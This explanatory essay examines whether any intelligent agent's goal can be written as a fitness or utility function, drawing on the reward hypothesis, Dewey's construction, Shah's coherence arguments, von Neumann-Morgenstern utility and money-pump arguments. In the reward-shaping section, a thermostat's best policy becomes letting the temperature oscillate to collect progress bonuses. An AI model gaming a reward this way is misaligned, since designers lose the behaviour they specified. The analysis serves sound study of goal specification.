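# Can every intelligent agent's goal be encoded as a fitness function over a metric space? Arguments for and against

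## What it means to encode a goal as a fitness function

A fitness function assigns a number to each item in a collection, with higher numbers for items that better serve a goal. Programmers use fitness functions in simulated evolution to decide which designs to keep. Economists use a similar function, the utility function, to describe what people want, and researchers use another, the reward function, to train machines by trial and error. A metric space is a collection of items, called points, with a distance defined between every two of them. The question is whether a fitness function over a metric space can fully express every goal that an intelligent agent might have.

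A thermostat makes an easy first case. Set the dial to 20 degrees. Once a minute the device reads the temperature of the room in whole degrees, and then it warms the room by one degree, cools it by one degree or does nothing. The points of the space are temperatures, the distance between two of them is the difference in degrees (so 17 and 21 are 4 apart), and the fitness function is

f(x) = −|x − 20|

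The fitness function is minus the distance to the target of 20 degrees, so it gives 0 at 20 degrees, −2 at 18 and −3 at 23. The same method works in any metric space when the goal is to get as close as possible to one point. The disagreement is mainly about goals that don't have this form.

### The terms

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a person or a chess program. The word "goal" is less precise. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in *Agent Design Space*, starts with a simple goal, a proposition that the agent wants to be true in the end (Sam has coffee), then gives the example of a doctor who has to weigh suffering, life expectancy and cost. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers in reinforcement learning, the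 study of machines that learn from rewards, use "goal" to mean both the largest possible total reward and an accomplishment such as grasping a spoon.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses more exact terms. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as "17, warm, 18, warm, 19, warm, 20, nothing". A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after each history. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes or histories. Policies lead to lotteries because the world is unpredictable. If a draught sometimes gets into the room, a thermostat with the same policy can produce different temperature logs on different days, each with its own probability.

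A preference relation says which options are at least as good as which others. It is complete if, for any two options, it ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over histories. The environment limits which histories can occur but is not part of the goal.

A utility function is a fitness function on outcomes that ranks them as the agent's preferences do. In the stricter sense common in decision theory, its probability-weighted average must also rank lotteries as the agent does. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards over time. A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation (or state) and action. If the thermostat receives the Markov reward f(x) every minute, this function of single temperatures also gives a score to a whole history.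 For example, a morning that runs 17, 18, 19, 20 scores −3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −6.

In a metric space, distance must be the same in both directions and zero only between a point and itself. Going through a third point is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).

### Where the idea comes from

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the picture of fitness as a landscape in 1932. Stadler, in *Fitness Landscapes*, reduces it to three ingredients: a set of configurations, some notion of nearness or accessibility among them, and a function from the set to the real numbers. *Smoothing representation of fitness landscapes* states that the set of gene sequences is a metric space under the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two sequences differ. A sequence's fitness could be a vector of several numbers, but the paper uses one positive number for simplicity. That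 choice is uncontroversial in a model of gene sequences, but much of the dispute over whether all goals can be encoded this way is about the step from several numbers to one.

Evolutionary computation adopted the same three ingredients. A program scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and breeds new ones from the best. It uses the distance to determine which candidates are neighbours.

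Economists start with preferences and ask whether any function matches them. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known conditions under which one does.

The boldest claim is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that one can well think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". (A scalar is a single number.) *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the field's dogmas. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". That is correct, and the same applies to the wider question about fitness functions. Anyone who answers that question has to make three choices first.

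### What the points are

Suppose the thermostat's owner hates hearing the boiler switch on and off, and wants 20 degrees with at most four switches an hour. No function on temperatures can express this goal, because two evenings with identical temperatures can differ in the number of switches, and the function would have to give them the same values.

The problem goes away if the points are histories, because the function can then score each history by its temperatures and subtract 10 for every switch after the fourth. Using richer points is the standard way to defend a "yes" answer, and one can move from states to histories, and from histories to lotteries or whole policies. The drawback is that the space can become too large for anyone to write the function out. With thirty possible temperatures and three actions, there are 90 possibilities each minute and about 10^117 histories of a single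 hour. A function on that space exists mathematically, but nobody is going to list its values one by one.

### Whether the space comes first

One can fix the space and the distance before looking at the goal, or choose them to suit it. Stadler deliberately leaves nearness vague and describes three ways to organise a space: by the moves that turn one configuration into another, by the probabilities of those moves, or by a distance. These can give different structures. If the thermostat has a heater but no cooler, going from 17 to 20 degrees might take three minutes, while going from 20 to 17 may take all night. Travel time between temperatures is then a valid notion of accessibility, but it is not a metric, because a metric must be the same in both directions.

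Living things probably don't have a state space before they have a goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that biological agents typically have no true set of states given in advance, because what belongs in a state depends on the current goal. For example, someone trying to cross a busy road needs a state that includes where the crossing is.

If we can choose any distance, requiring the fitness function f to be defined over a metric space rules out almost nothing. Any set becomes a metric space if we define every two different points to be 1 apart. Under that distance, 19 degrees is as far from 20 degrees as 0 degrees is, and f is still a function on the space.

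Distance matters when the function also has to respect it, for example by being continuous, which roughly means that very close points get very close values. Distance also matters for search. Suppose a function gives 1 to 20 degrees and 0 to every other temperature. A thermostat at 17 degrees that looks one minute ahead compares 16, 17 and 18, gets 0 for all three, and has no reason to turn on the heat. The function f also has its maximum at 20, but it increases with every degree on the way there.

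### What the function has to preserve

The last choice is what "without losing anything" means. People misunderstand each other most over this choice, so it helps to distinguish four grades of encoding.

A behavioural encoding is a function whose maximiser acts exactly as the agent does. The function f meets this definition. From 17 degrees, the best of 16, 17 and 18 is 18, and from 21, the best of 20, 21 and 22 is 20. Many other functions also meet it. For example, the function k matches f below 20 but gives each degree above 20 ten times the weight. A machine that maximises k heats below 20, cools above 20 and rests at 20, as the original does.

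Yet f and k disagree about which of two temperatures is better. Under f, 21 degrees (−1) beats 17 degrees (−3); under k, 21 degrees scores −10 and loses. The thermostat's behaviour cannot settle the matter, because it never gets to choose between 17 and 21. The owner can. If she says that nearer to 20 is always better, f is an ordinal encoding of her goal, a function that ranks all options in the same order as she does, and k is not. (Strictly, the goal now belongs to the owner and the thermostat only serves it. Bowling and colleagues treat both cases, preferences that the agent holds and preferences that a designer holds for it.)

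Squaring the distance gives g(x) = −(x − 20)², which ranks the temperatures exactly as f does and so is an equally good ordinal encoding. But the two functions can rank lotteries differently. Suppose the owner must choose between 18 degrees for certain and a coin flip between 20 and 17. Under f, the certain option scores −2 and the coin flip averages −1.5, so the flip is better. Under g, the certain option scores −4 and the flip averages −4.5, so the flip is worse. An expected-utility encoding is a function on outcomes whose average ranks all lotteries as the agent does, so at most one of f and g can be an expected-utility encoding for this owner. It is f if she minds every degree equally, but it might be g, or neither, if large misses bother her more than in proportion to their size.

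An explanatory encoding is simpler than the behaviour it describes and predicts choices in new situations. Suppose we recorded what the thermostat would do after every history, then defined a function that gives 1 to the recorded action and 0 to the other two. This function encodes the behaviour perfectly, but it is useless as an explanation because it is as long as the record and adds nothing to it. The function f, by contrast, fits on one line and predicts what the thermostat will do on a freezing night that nobody has yet observed. But if the thermostat had a motor that could close an open window, f would wrongly predict that it would use the motor to keep the room warm, when a real thermostat would keep heating with the window open.

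Sutton discussed the thermostat when he asked what it means to have a goal. His answer, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In this view, a system seeks a goal when it is more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A resident does well to think of the thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

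Three of the four grades are linked by implication, and the fourth, explanation, is separate. An expected-utility encoding is always an ordinal one, because a certain outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. An ordinal encoding of the options in front of an agent also gives its behaviour, provided that the agent picks the option it ranks highest and there are no ties. But an encoding can reproduce behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it, as the 0-and-1 function does, while a rough formula that gets one choice in fifty wrong may explain a great deal.

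Bowling and colleagues doubt that the behavioural grade is enough to count as encoding a goal. If a goal only specifies what to do, then pursuing it is only carrying out the specification, and they suspect that intelligence involves more than that. This seems right, because a goal is supposed to be something an agent can hold fixed as circumstances change and use to work out what to do. The behavioural grade may still be useful, but showing that it is universal would establish rather little.

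### Form and meaning

If f and k produce the same behaviour, and f and g produce the same ranking, how many goals are there? In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) approach this question using the linguistic distinction between form and meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. Abel and Ho argue that goals work similarly, with rewards and utilities as the form. A reward of 7 or the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 means nothing on its own. The meaning is the preferences the numbers represent, which in their account are preferences over policies.

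Two functions encode the same goal when they represent the same preferences. Tripling f and adding 7 gives every temperature a new number but leaves every choice the same, including choices between lotteries. In Stadler's simpler example, physicists minimise energy where biologists maximise fitness, and replacing f with −f converts one description into the other. The functions f and g encode the same goal if it only ranks temperatures, but not if it also ranks lotteries, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function is unique once its zero point and unit are fixed, and squaring changes more than those.

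Some changes to a fitness function look harmless but change the goal it encodes. Abel and Ho discuss reward shaping, where a designer adds intermediate rewards to encourage progress. Suppose that the thermostat gets f(x) every minute plus a bonus of 2 for each degree of progress towards 20. Staying at 20 gains nothing. Letting the room cool to 19 loses 1 and warming it again gains 2, so the best policy is now to let the temperature go up and down forever. If the designer also subtracts 2 for each degree the temperature moves away from 20, the round trip loses 1 overall, and staying at 20 is best again. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that, to leave the best policy unchanged, each bonus must be a difference between the values of two situations, so that gains and losses cancel around any loop.

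Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Even if they are right, one still has to ask which preference relations can be represented numerically. An opponent of fitness functions can therefore dispute either that every goal can be expressed as a preference relation or that every such relation has a numerical form.

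### The positions

There are two main arguments for "yes":

- Any behaviour at all maximises some function, since one can always build a function that gives full marks to whatever the agent does. This aims at a behavioural encoding.
- An agent whose preferences are coherent, in a sense that theorems make precise, has a utility function. This aims at an ordinal or an expected-utility encoding.

And there are four for "no":

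- Some consistent and complete rankings do not fit into the real numbers, and on some metric spaces even continuous preferences can lack a utility function.
- Some agents leave options unranked. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so a single fitness function cannot leave a gap.
- Some goals concern the order of events, limits that the agent must never cross, or attitudes to risk, and a Markov reward summed over time cannot express all of them.
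- Some goals have a target that shifts as the agent pursues it, or no complete set of outcomes on which to define a function.

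## The argument that any behaviour maximises some function

The shortest argument for "yes" needs only a function that gives the highest score to whatever the agent does. The argument does not assume that the agent wants anything.

An even simpler version of the argument uses a function that gives everything a score of 0. Every agent maximises this function, since nothing scores higher, but it fits all agents equally well and so does not encode any particular agent's goal. A serious version has to score the agent's own behaviour above everything else.

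### Dewey's construction

Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011) compares ways to design extremely intelligent machines so that they keep acting as their makers intended. One design is an agent that has a utility function on histories and chooses actions that maximise its expected utility. Dewey argues that such agents can't all share a pattern of behaviour, because every agent can be written as one of them.

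His argument starts from an agent A that doesn't randomise, so that the history so far settles its next action. Define

U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one A would have taken at that point

U(h) = 0 otherwise

The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that it reaches the end without departing from A. A never departs from itself, so it has an expected utility of 1, which is the highest possible, and A is therefore a maximiser. Any other policy with an expected utility of 1 has probability 0 of departing from A, so it takes A's action after every history it has any chance of reaching. All maximisers of U therefore act as A does. This holds in any environment, because the definition of U doesn't depend on the environment.

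For a small example, take a robot that turns left or right, sees a lamp light up green or red, and then turns left or right again. Robot A starts with a left turn, then goes left on green and right on red. There are eight possible histories (two first turns, two colours, two second turns). U gives 1 to "left, green, left" and "left, red, right", and 0 to the other six. If the lamp shows green 70% of the time, the policies score as follows:

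| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Left, then left on green and right on red (A itself) | 1 |
| Left, then left whatever the colour | 0.7 |
| Left, then right whatever the colour | 0.3 |
| Left, then right on green and left on red | 0 |
| Right, then anything | 0 |

If the lamp were always green, the policy "left, then left whatever the colour" would also score 1, but it would behave exactly as A does.

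The construction does lose one thing. A has a rule for every history, including those that begin with a right turn, which might happen if a wheel slipped. U gives 0 to all such histories whatever comes next, so a maximiser of U that found itself there would have no reason to prefer one turn to the other. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses a variant without this gap. In the version that Shah sets out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the agent earns 1 at each step where it does what A would do after the history so far, and 0 at each step where it doesn't. After a wrong first turn, the robot can still earn the second point by going back to A's rule. (This is not a Markov reward, because each point depends on the whole history.)

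Adding up points can fail when the agent's actions affect how long the interaction lasts. Suppose a device switches itself off at minute 10, but would carry on as normal if it missed that moment. It earns 10 points. If it skipped the switch-off, it would lose the point for minute 10 but earn one for every minute after that, so by minute 12 it would have 11. Switching off therefore doesn't maximise the total. Dewey's all-or-nothing score avoids this problem, and either score works for an agent that never stops.

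The argument so far has not used a distance. A natural distance between two endless histories is 1/2^n, where n is the first step at which they differ. U is not continuous under this distance, because a history that follows A for a million steps and then departs from it is extremely close to one that never departs, yet the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. A continuous replacement gives a history 0 if it never departs from A, and −1/2^n if it first departs at step n. This score is minus the distance to the nearest history without a departure, so close histories get close scores, and a policy still reaches the maximum average of 0 only if it acts as A does.

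### Agents that randomise

Dewey's proof assumes that the agent A is deterministic, but some sensible agents choose actions at random. A careful player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move with probability 1/3, so that an opponent has no pattern to exploit. The proof doesn't show whether a utility function can make this the only best policy.

Let u(rock), u(paper) and u(scissors) be any numbers at all. A policy that makes these throws with probabilities r, p and s has the average utility

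r × u(rock) + p × u(paper) + s × u(scissors)

The expected value of throwing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is the average of the three throws' values, which can't exceed the largest of them. If the values are 1, 0.9 and 1.1, for example, the equal mixture averages 1, while always throwing scissors gets 1.1. Some single throw will always beat the mixture unless all three values are equal, in which case every policy ties, including always throwing rock.

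Even a utility function that scores whole histories can't make randomising better than every deterministic policy. Following a randomised policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random at the start and then following it. The randomised policy's expected utility is therefore a weighted average of theirs, so at least one deterministic policy does at least as well. Some goals with hard limits call for randomising, as some children's games do.

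Dewey's construction can be made to work if the player has a die and the roll counts as an observation. The policy "rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4, scissors on 5 or 6" is then deterministic, and U encodes it. But U then gives 0 to a player who throws scissors on 1 or 2 and rock on 5 or 6, even though an opponent who can't see the die couldn't tell the two players apart.

### A function on policies

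It is cleaner to change the points. Let each point of the space be a whole policy, take any distance d between policies, and score a policy p by

f(p) = −d(p, A)

Distance is zero only between a point and itself, so A scores 0 and every other policy scores less. This proof works for any agent, random or not, and with any metric. If a behavioural encoding is enough, the answer to the question, taken literally, is "yes".

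For rock, paper, scissors, one possible distance between policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in the three probabilities. Always throwing the same move is then 2/3 away from the equal mixture and scores −2/3. A player who throws rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time scores −1/6. Mixing the three constant policies in equal parts gives a policy that scores 0, which is higher than any average of their scores could be.

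For policies that cover many steps, the distance has to account for every step. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, one can list the histories, compute the same kind of distance after each one, and add up the results with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every history gets some weight, so f also separates policies that differ only in what they would do after a mistake. The function f is always continuous because, by the triangle inequality, the scores of two policies never differ by more than the distance between them.

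However, f ranks all other policies by how closely they resemble A, and an agent's goal is rarely resemblance to itself. Suppose a strong chess player has two imitators. The first chooses a different but equally good move in a hundred positions. The second copies the player everywhere except in one common position, where it gives away its queen. If the distance counts the positions in which two players differ, f ranks the second imitator far above the first, although the chess player, who wants to win, would prefer the first.

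Some functions on policies do better than this. For example, we can score each rock-paper-scissors policy by its average result against the opponent that does best against it, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Always throwing rock scores −1, because that opponent always throws paper. Throwing rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time scores −1/4. Only the equal mixture scores 0, since any imbalance gives some opponent an edge. This function has the same maximum as f, but it comes from the rules of the game, so we can write it down without observing a player.

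### The charge of emptiness

The main objection is based on the fact that one must already know what A does to write down U or f. Shah raised it against the argument that a very intelligent AI system would look like an expected-utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. According to that argument, the system would look like one because it would avoid any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Shah replies that every policy already looks like an expected-utility maximiser.

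His example is a robot that always twitches. If a utility function gives the highest score to twitching at every step, the robot maximises expected utility perfectly. Yet it isn't goal-directed in any ordinary sense, such as the one Grace (2021) uses in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where being goal-directed means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

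Twitching constantly is different from having the goal of twitching as much as possible. If the robot's battery lasts for a thousand twitches and there is a charger within reach, an agent with that goal would pause to plug itself in, while this robot twitches until the battery dies. A function that counts twitches would at least describe a recognisable goal, but it doesn't fit the robot's behaviour. Dewey's function fits only because it gives 0 to any history with a pause in it.

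Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, says utility functions are such a broad formalism that practically any behaviour fits one. He concludes that the framework doesn't constrain what we should expect of powerful AI. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe, which would include a stone on a beach. Each object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

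Anyone who sees the thermostat cool a room at 15 degrees knows that its function is not minus the distance to 20 degrees. But no observation could show that the device maximises no function at all, because some function fits whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories of behaviour, since a utility function can always rate the history that happened above every other.

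Even an apparent blunder maximises some function. Suppose a trader swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for the original apple, and pays a penny each time. The trader now has the same apple and three pennies less, but a function that gives 1 only to this exact history counts it as a success. Sometimes that is the right description. AI Impacts points out that an airline could boast of having pumped money out of its passengers in this way, and the passengers wouldn't worry. People who fly out and back have paid to end up where they started, but they wanted the trip. The trader may simply be confused. A function chosen to give the top score to whatever the agent did can't distinguish the two cases, so no agent could ever fail at its own goal.

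The argument doesn't help with prediction either. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a companion to Shah's post, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches through the continuations for the best move, and the other looks up every move in a table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses. After that, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the one with the table loses to almost anyone.

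Someone could have predicted this by thinking of the searching program as trying to win, but not by using Dewey's function. A function built from games under the old rules is the same for both programs and has no values for games under the new ones. Building it from the complete policies, including every move under the new rules, requires already knowing what would happen.

Like the 0-and-1 function for the thermostat, U is no simpler than the behaviour it describes. A machine that maximises U has to work out what A would do, label that action with a 1, and then take it. The machine would do the same thing without the labelling. Critics call this the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

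### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the construction can concede all of this and say that it doesn't matter, because a function can exist without being informative. The existence result is still useful against the claim that human beings, for example, are too inconsistent for any utility function to describe what they do. It also has some practical content, because if a computer could work out an agent's next action from the history so far, a computer could also evaluate U on any finite history. One could then, in principle, build a utility maximiser that behaves exactly as the agent does.

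The defenders are right that such a function always exists, and Shah relies on the theorem himself. But this version of the claim doesn't distinguish things that have goals from things that don't, because it is as true of a stone as of a chess player.

A better reply is that the claim is empty only because it allows any function on any points, and restricting either gives it content. The same is true in curve fitting. Any ten measurements taken at different times lie on some polynomial of degree nine or less, so finding one teaches us nothing. But if they lie on a straight line, we have learned a lot, because most sets of ten don't.

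Suppose we restrict the outcomes so that the function may depend only on where the robot with the lamp ends up. Each left turn moves it one metre to the left, and each right turn moves it one metre to the right. On green, A finishes two metres to the left when it could have returned to its starting point. On red, it returns to its starting point when it could have finished two metres to the left. For A to be the only best policy, the function would have to rate two metres left both above and below the starting point, which is impossible. One trial with each colour is therefore enough to refute the claim that A is the only best policy for some function of final position. The twitching robot fails a similar test if the function may not depend on the robot's own movements, because twitching that changes nothing else in the world only ties with lying still.

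Limiting the function's complexity also gives the claim some content. An agent that faces 30 different situations, with two possible actions in each, has 2^30 possible policies, or about a billion. There are only about two million descriptions of at most 20 binary digits. Each describes at most one function, and each function has at most one policy as its unique maximiser. So fewer than one in 500 of these policies can be the unique best policy for a function that short, and learning that an agent has one of them is informative. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* defends a related claim: if it is a good idea to model something as an expected utility maximiser, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed. Several proposed measures of goal-directedness are meant to identify when the model is a good one.

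But each restriction needs its own defence. Final positions leave out what matters to the owner who hates hearing the boiler switch on and off, while whole histories include so much detail that they rule out nothing. A limit of 20 binary digits is arbitrary, and any limit depends on the language used to write the functions. Shah agrees that nobody would build an agent with a utility function as strange as the twitching robot's, but he points out that this is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from the mathematics of maximisation.

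## The argument that coherent preferences always yield a utility function

The other main argument for "yes" starts from preferences instead of behaviour. If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, there is a utility function that ranks the options as the agent does. Unlike the claim that every agent maximises some function, this argument doesn't cover agents whose preferences break the conditions. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has no utility function over these drinks, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than cocoa, and cocoa a higher number than tea.

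### Rankings of a countable list

Suppose the options are countable, meaning that we can list them as number 1, number 2 and so on, even if the list never ends. Suppose also that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, where transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. We can then construct an ordinal encoding by giving option number k a weight of 1/2^k and setting each option's utility to the sum of the weights of all the options the agent ranks below it.

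For example, a café sells four drinks. One customer likes coffee best, tea and cocoa equally, and water least. In the order of the menu, the recipe gives:

| Drink | Number | Weight | Drinks it beats | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 1/2 | Water | 1/8 |
| Coffee | 2 | 1/4 | Tea, water, cocoa | 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16 |
| Water | 3 | 1/8 | None | 0 |
| Cocoa | 4 | 1/16 | Water | 1/8 |

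To see why this always works, take any two options x and y. By completeness, either one beats the other or they are equally good. If x beats y, then by transitivity x also beats everything that y beats, so its utility is higher than y's by at least the weight of y itself. If x and y are equally good, they beat exactly the same options and have the same utility.

The weights shrink so that the sum never exceeds 1, even for an option that beats infinitely many others. If someone always prefers a longer walk and can choose any fraction of a kilometre, every walk beats infinitely many shorter ones, so just counting the beaten options couldn't rank the walks. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* generalizes this idea by defining an option's utility as the size of the set of options worse than it.

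The numbers depend on the order of the list. If the order were water, tea, cocoa, coffee, then coffee would get 7/8, tea and cocoa would each get 1/2, and water would get 0. These numbers represent only the ranking, which would stay the same.

Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many possible observations and actions and histories of finite length, so there are only countably many histories. Every complete and transitive ranking of them therefore has an ordinal encoding, including the ranking of the thermostat owner who hates hearing the boiler switch on and off. *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I* (Droganova and Iliev, 2013) reports a theorem of Peter Fishburn's that allows uncountably many options, as long as they fall into countably many levels of preference. There are uncountably many exact temperatures, for instance, but an owner who only notices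 whole degrees sorts them into countably many levels. With uncountably many levels, some rankings have a utility function and others don't.

### From rankings to lotteries

The two sets of café numbers rank the drinks alike but, as with the thermostat functions f and g, they disagree about some lotteries, such as a coin flip between coffee and water against a tea for certain. For an expected-utility encoding, we need to know how the agent ranks lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms about that ranking, in which A, B and C stand for any lotteries:

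- **Completeness.** The agent's preferences over lotteries are complete.
- **Transitivity.** They are also transitive.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

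Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with a choice between two equally weighted coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, because the coins are otherwise the same.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes whose average ranks the lotteries as the agent does. (This version covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes.)

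We can construct u for three outcomes by asking a single question. Suppose the thermostat owner prefers 20 degrees to 18, and 18 to 17. We set u(20) = 1 and u(17) = 0. We then ask her what probability p makes "20 degrees with probability p, otherwise 17" as good as 18 degrees for certain. Continuity guarantees that she has an answer. If she says 0.6, then u(18) = 0.6, because that is the average utility of the lottery she finds equally good.

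Her answer determines how she must rank every other lottery over the three temperatures. For example, if she has an even chance of 18 or 17 degrees, then by independence we can replace the 18 with the lottery she finds equally good. She then has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of 20 degrees, and 17 otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of 20 and otherwise 17. That chance equals the lottery's average utility, and by independence, a bigger chance is better. So she must prefer the even chance of 18 or 17 to a 25% chance of 20 and otherwise 17. If she doesn't, she has broken an axiom, and no function on these temperatures can represent her preferences by expected utility.

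The owner's answer also distinguishes between f, which is minus the distance to 20 degrees, and g, which is minus the square of that distance. The break-even probability is 1/3 under f and 5/9 under g, so if she answers 0.6, neither is her utility function.

We can also assign utilities to outcomes outside the original range. If 10 degrees is worse than 17, we ask which mixture of 20 and 10 is as good as 17. Suppose she says a 75% chance of 20 and a 25% chance of 10. Then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × u(10) must equal 0, so u(10) = −3.

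We chose the values 0 and 1 arbitrarily. If we had given 17 degrees a utility of 100 and 20 degrees a utility of 300, then 18 degrees would have had to get 100 + 0.6 × 200 = 220. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, choosing a zero and a unit fixes every other value. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya, 2023) uses the same break-even mixtures to prove the general result that any two utility functions for the same preferences over lotteries differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Ratios of utilities therefore depend on the scale, so we can't meaningfully say that the owner likes 20 degrees twice as much as 18. We can say that going from 17 to 18 matters 1.5 times as much to her as going from 18 to 20, because the ratio of those differences is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 on every scale.

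Despite its name, the continuity axiom concerns probabilities, not distances between outcomes. Suppose an owner wants exactly 20 degrees and finds all other temperatures equally bad. Her preferences can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function u that is 1 at 20 degrees and 0 everywhere else, but this function jumps at 20. For u to be continuous with respect to distance, her preferences must meet a further condition. Hosoya gives one for any separable metric space, meaning a space in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Roughly, some growing series of regions must cover the space, and within each region the agent's preferences between lotteries must never reverse in the limit.

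The outcomes can also be whole histories. Bowling and colleagues show that u can then be split into rewards, with the reward for each step equal to the change in u at that step. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and they need a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward.

### The money pump against cycles

The theorem leaves open whether intelligent agents satisfy the axioms. Its defenders argue that rationality requires them to, and their best-known argument is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a story set in 1955. An academic could have one of three contracts:

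- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gives up only a little money for more prestige. But she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. She starts with A. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A, charging $20 for each swap. She accepts each time because she prefers the contract she is getting. She ends up with A again, $60 poorer, and still prefers C to A, so the dean can repeat the swaps.

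A function on whole histories could count this as a success, as it could for the trader who paid to swap fruit in a circle. The money pump argument rules that out by fixing the outcomes in advance. The academic cares only about her contract and her money, so she thinks having A with $60 less is worse than having A.

However, she can escape if she knows the dean's plan and looks ahead. Suppose the dean stops as soon as she refuses an offer. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would hold B and pay to swap it for A, ending with A and $60 less. So when the dean offers B for C, she is choosing between keeping C, having paid $20, and ending up with A, having paid $60. She would keep C. At the start, she is therefore choosing between A for free and C for $20. She takes C, paying $20 for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

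Gustafsson's answer is to collect the fee at the start. This time, the dean announces three offers and will stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay $20 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B for free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C for free.

She would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. So when she is offered B, she is really choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Because she looks ahead, she sees her choice at the start as one between A with $20 less and B. She prefers A even after the fee, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

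*Money Pump with Foresight* had already presented a pump that works on people who look ahead, using an exploiter who persists after a refusal. But applying it required assuming that the agent would keep trusting her own rationality even after choosing irrationally, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The scheme with the fee at the start avoids this assumption because accepting any offer ends the deal.

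One objection is that the academic could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that when the dean finally offers C in exchange for A, she prefers C, and her earlier plan gives her no reason to choose what she likes less. She might instead change her preferences to match the plan, but then she has given up her cyclic preferences, as the argument recommends.

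Another objection is that she may never meet such a dean. Gustafsson answers that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to face. That seems fair, but it limits what the argument can establish. He says the argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. So it gives us no reason to expect that agents with cyclic preferences will go broke or die out, or that the intelligent agents we meet won't have such preferences.

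### The money pump for independence

Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. (She gets nothing if she loses.) Many people find both preferences natural, but together they violate independence. Multiplying each chance in the first pair by 0.11 gives the second pair, so under independence she should rank both pairs the same way.

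Suppose she holds a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $5 million, decided by two draws. She has an 11% chance of surviving the first draw and, if she survives, a 10/11 chance of winning the second. An exploiter announces that if she survives the first draw, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket. She knows she would accept, so she realizes she effectively has an 11% chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her original ticket.

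Before the first draw, the exploiter offers to leave her alone for $20, payable whatever happens. She pays, because she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million even after the fee. But if she had refused both offers, she would have had the same ticket and $20 more, however the draws came out.

According to Gustafsson, the philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that this kind of argument relies on two different standards of rationality. The first requires the ticket holder to do what she prefers now, given the options still open to her, which is why we predict that she will sell the ticket after the first draw. The second requires her to do well by the preferences she had at the start, so she should have kept the ticket for free. Thoma argues that neither standard alone supports the whole argument, and that someone who violates independence can't always meet both.

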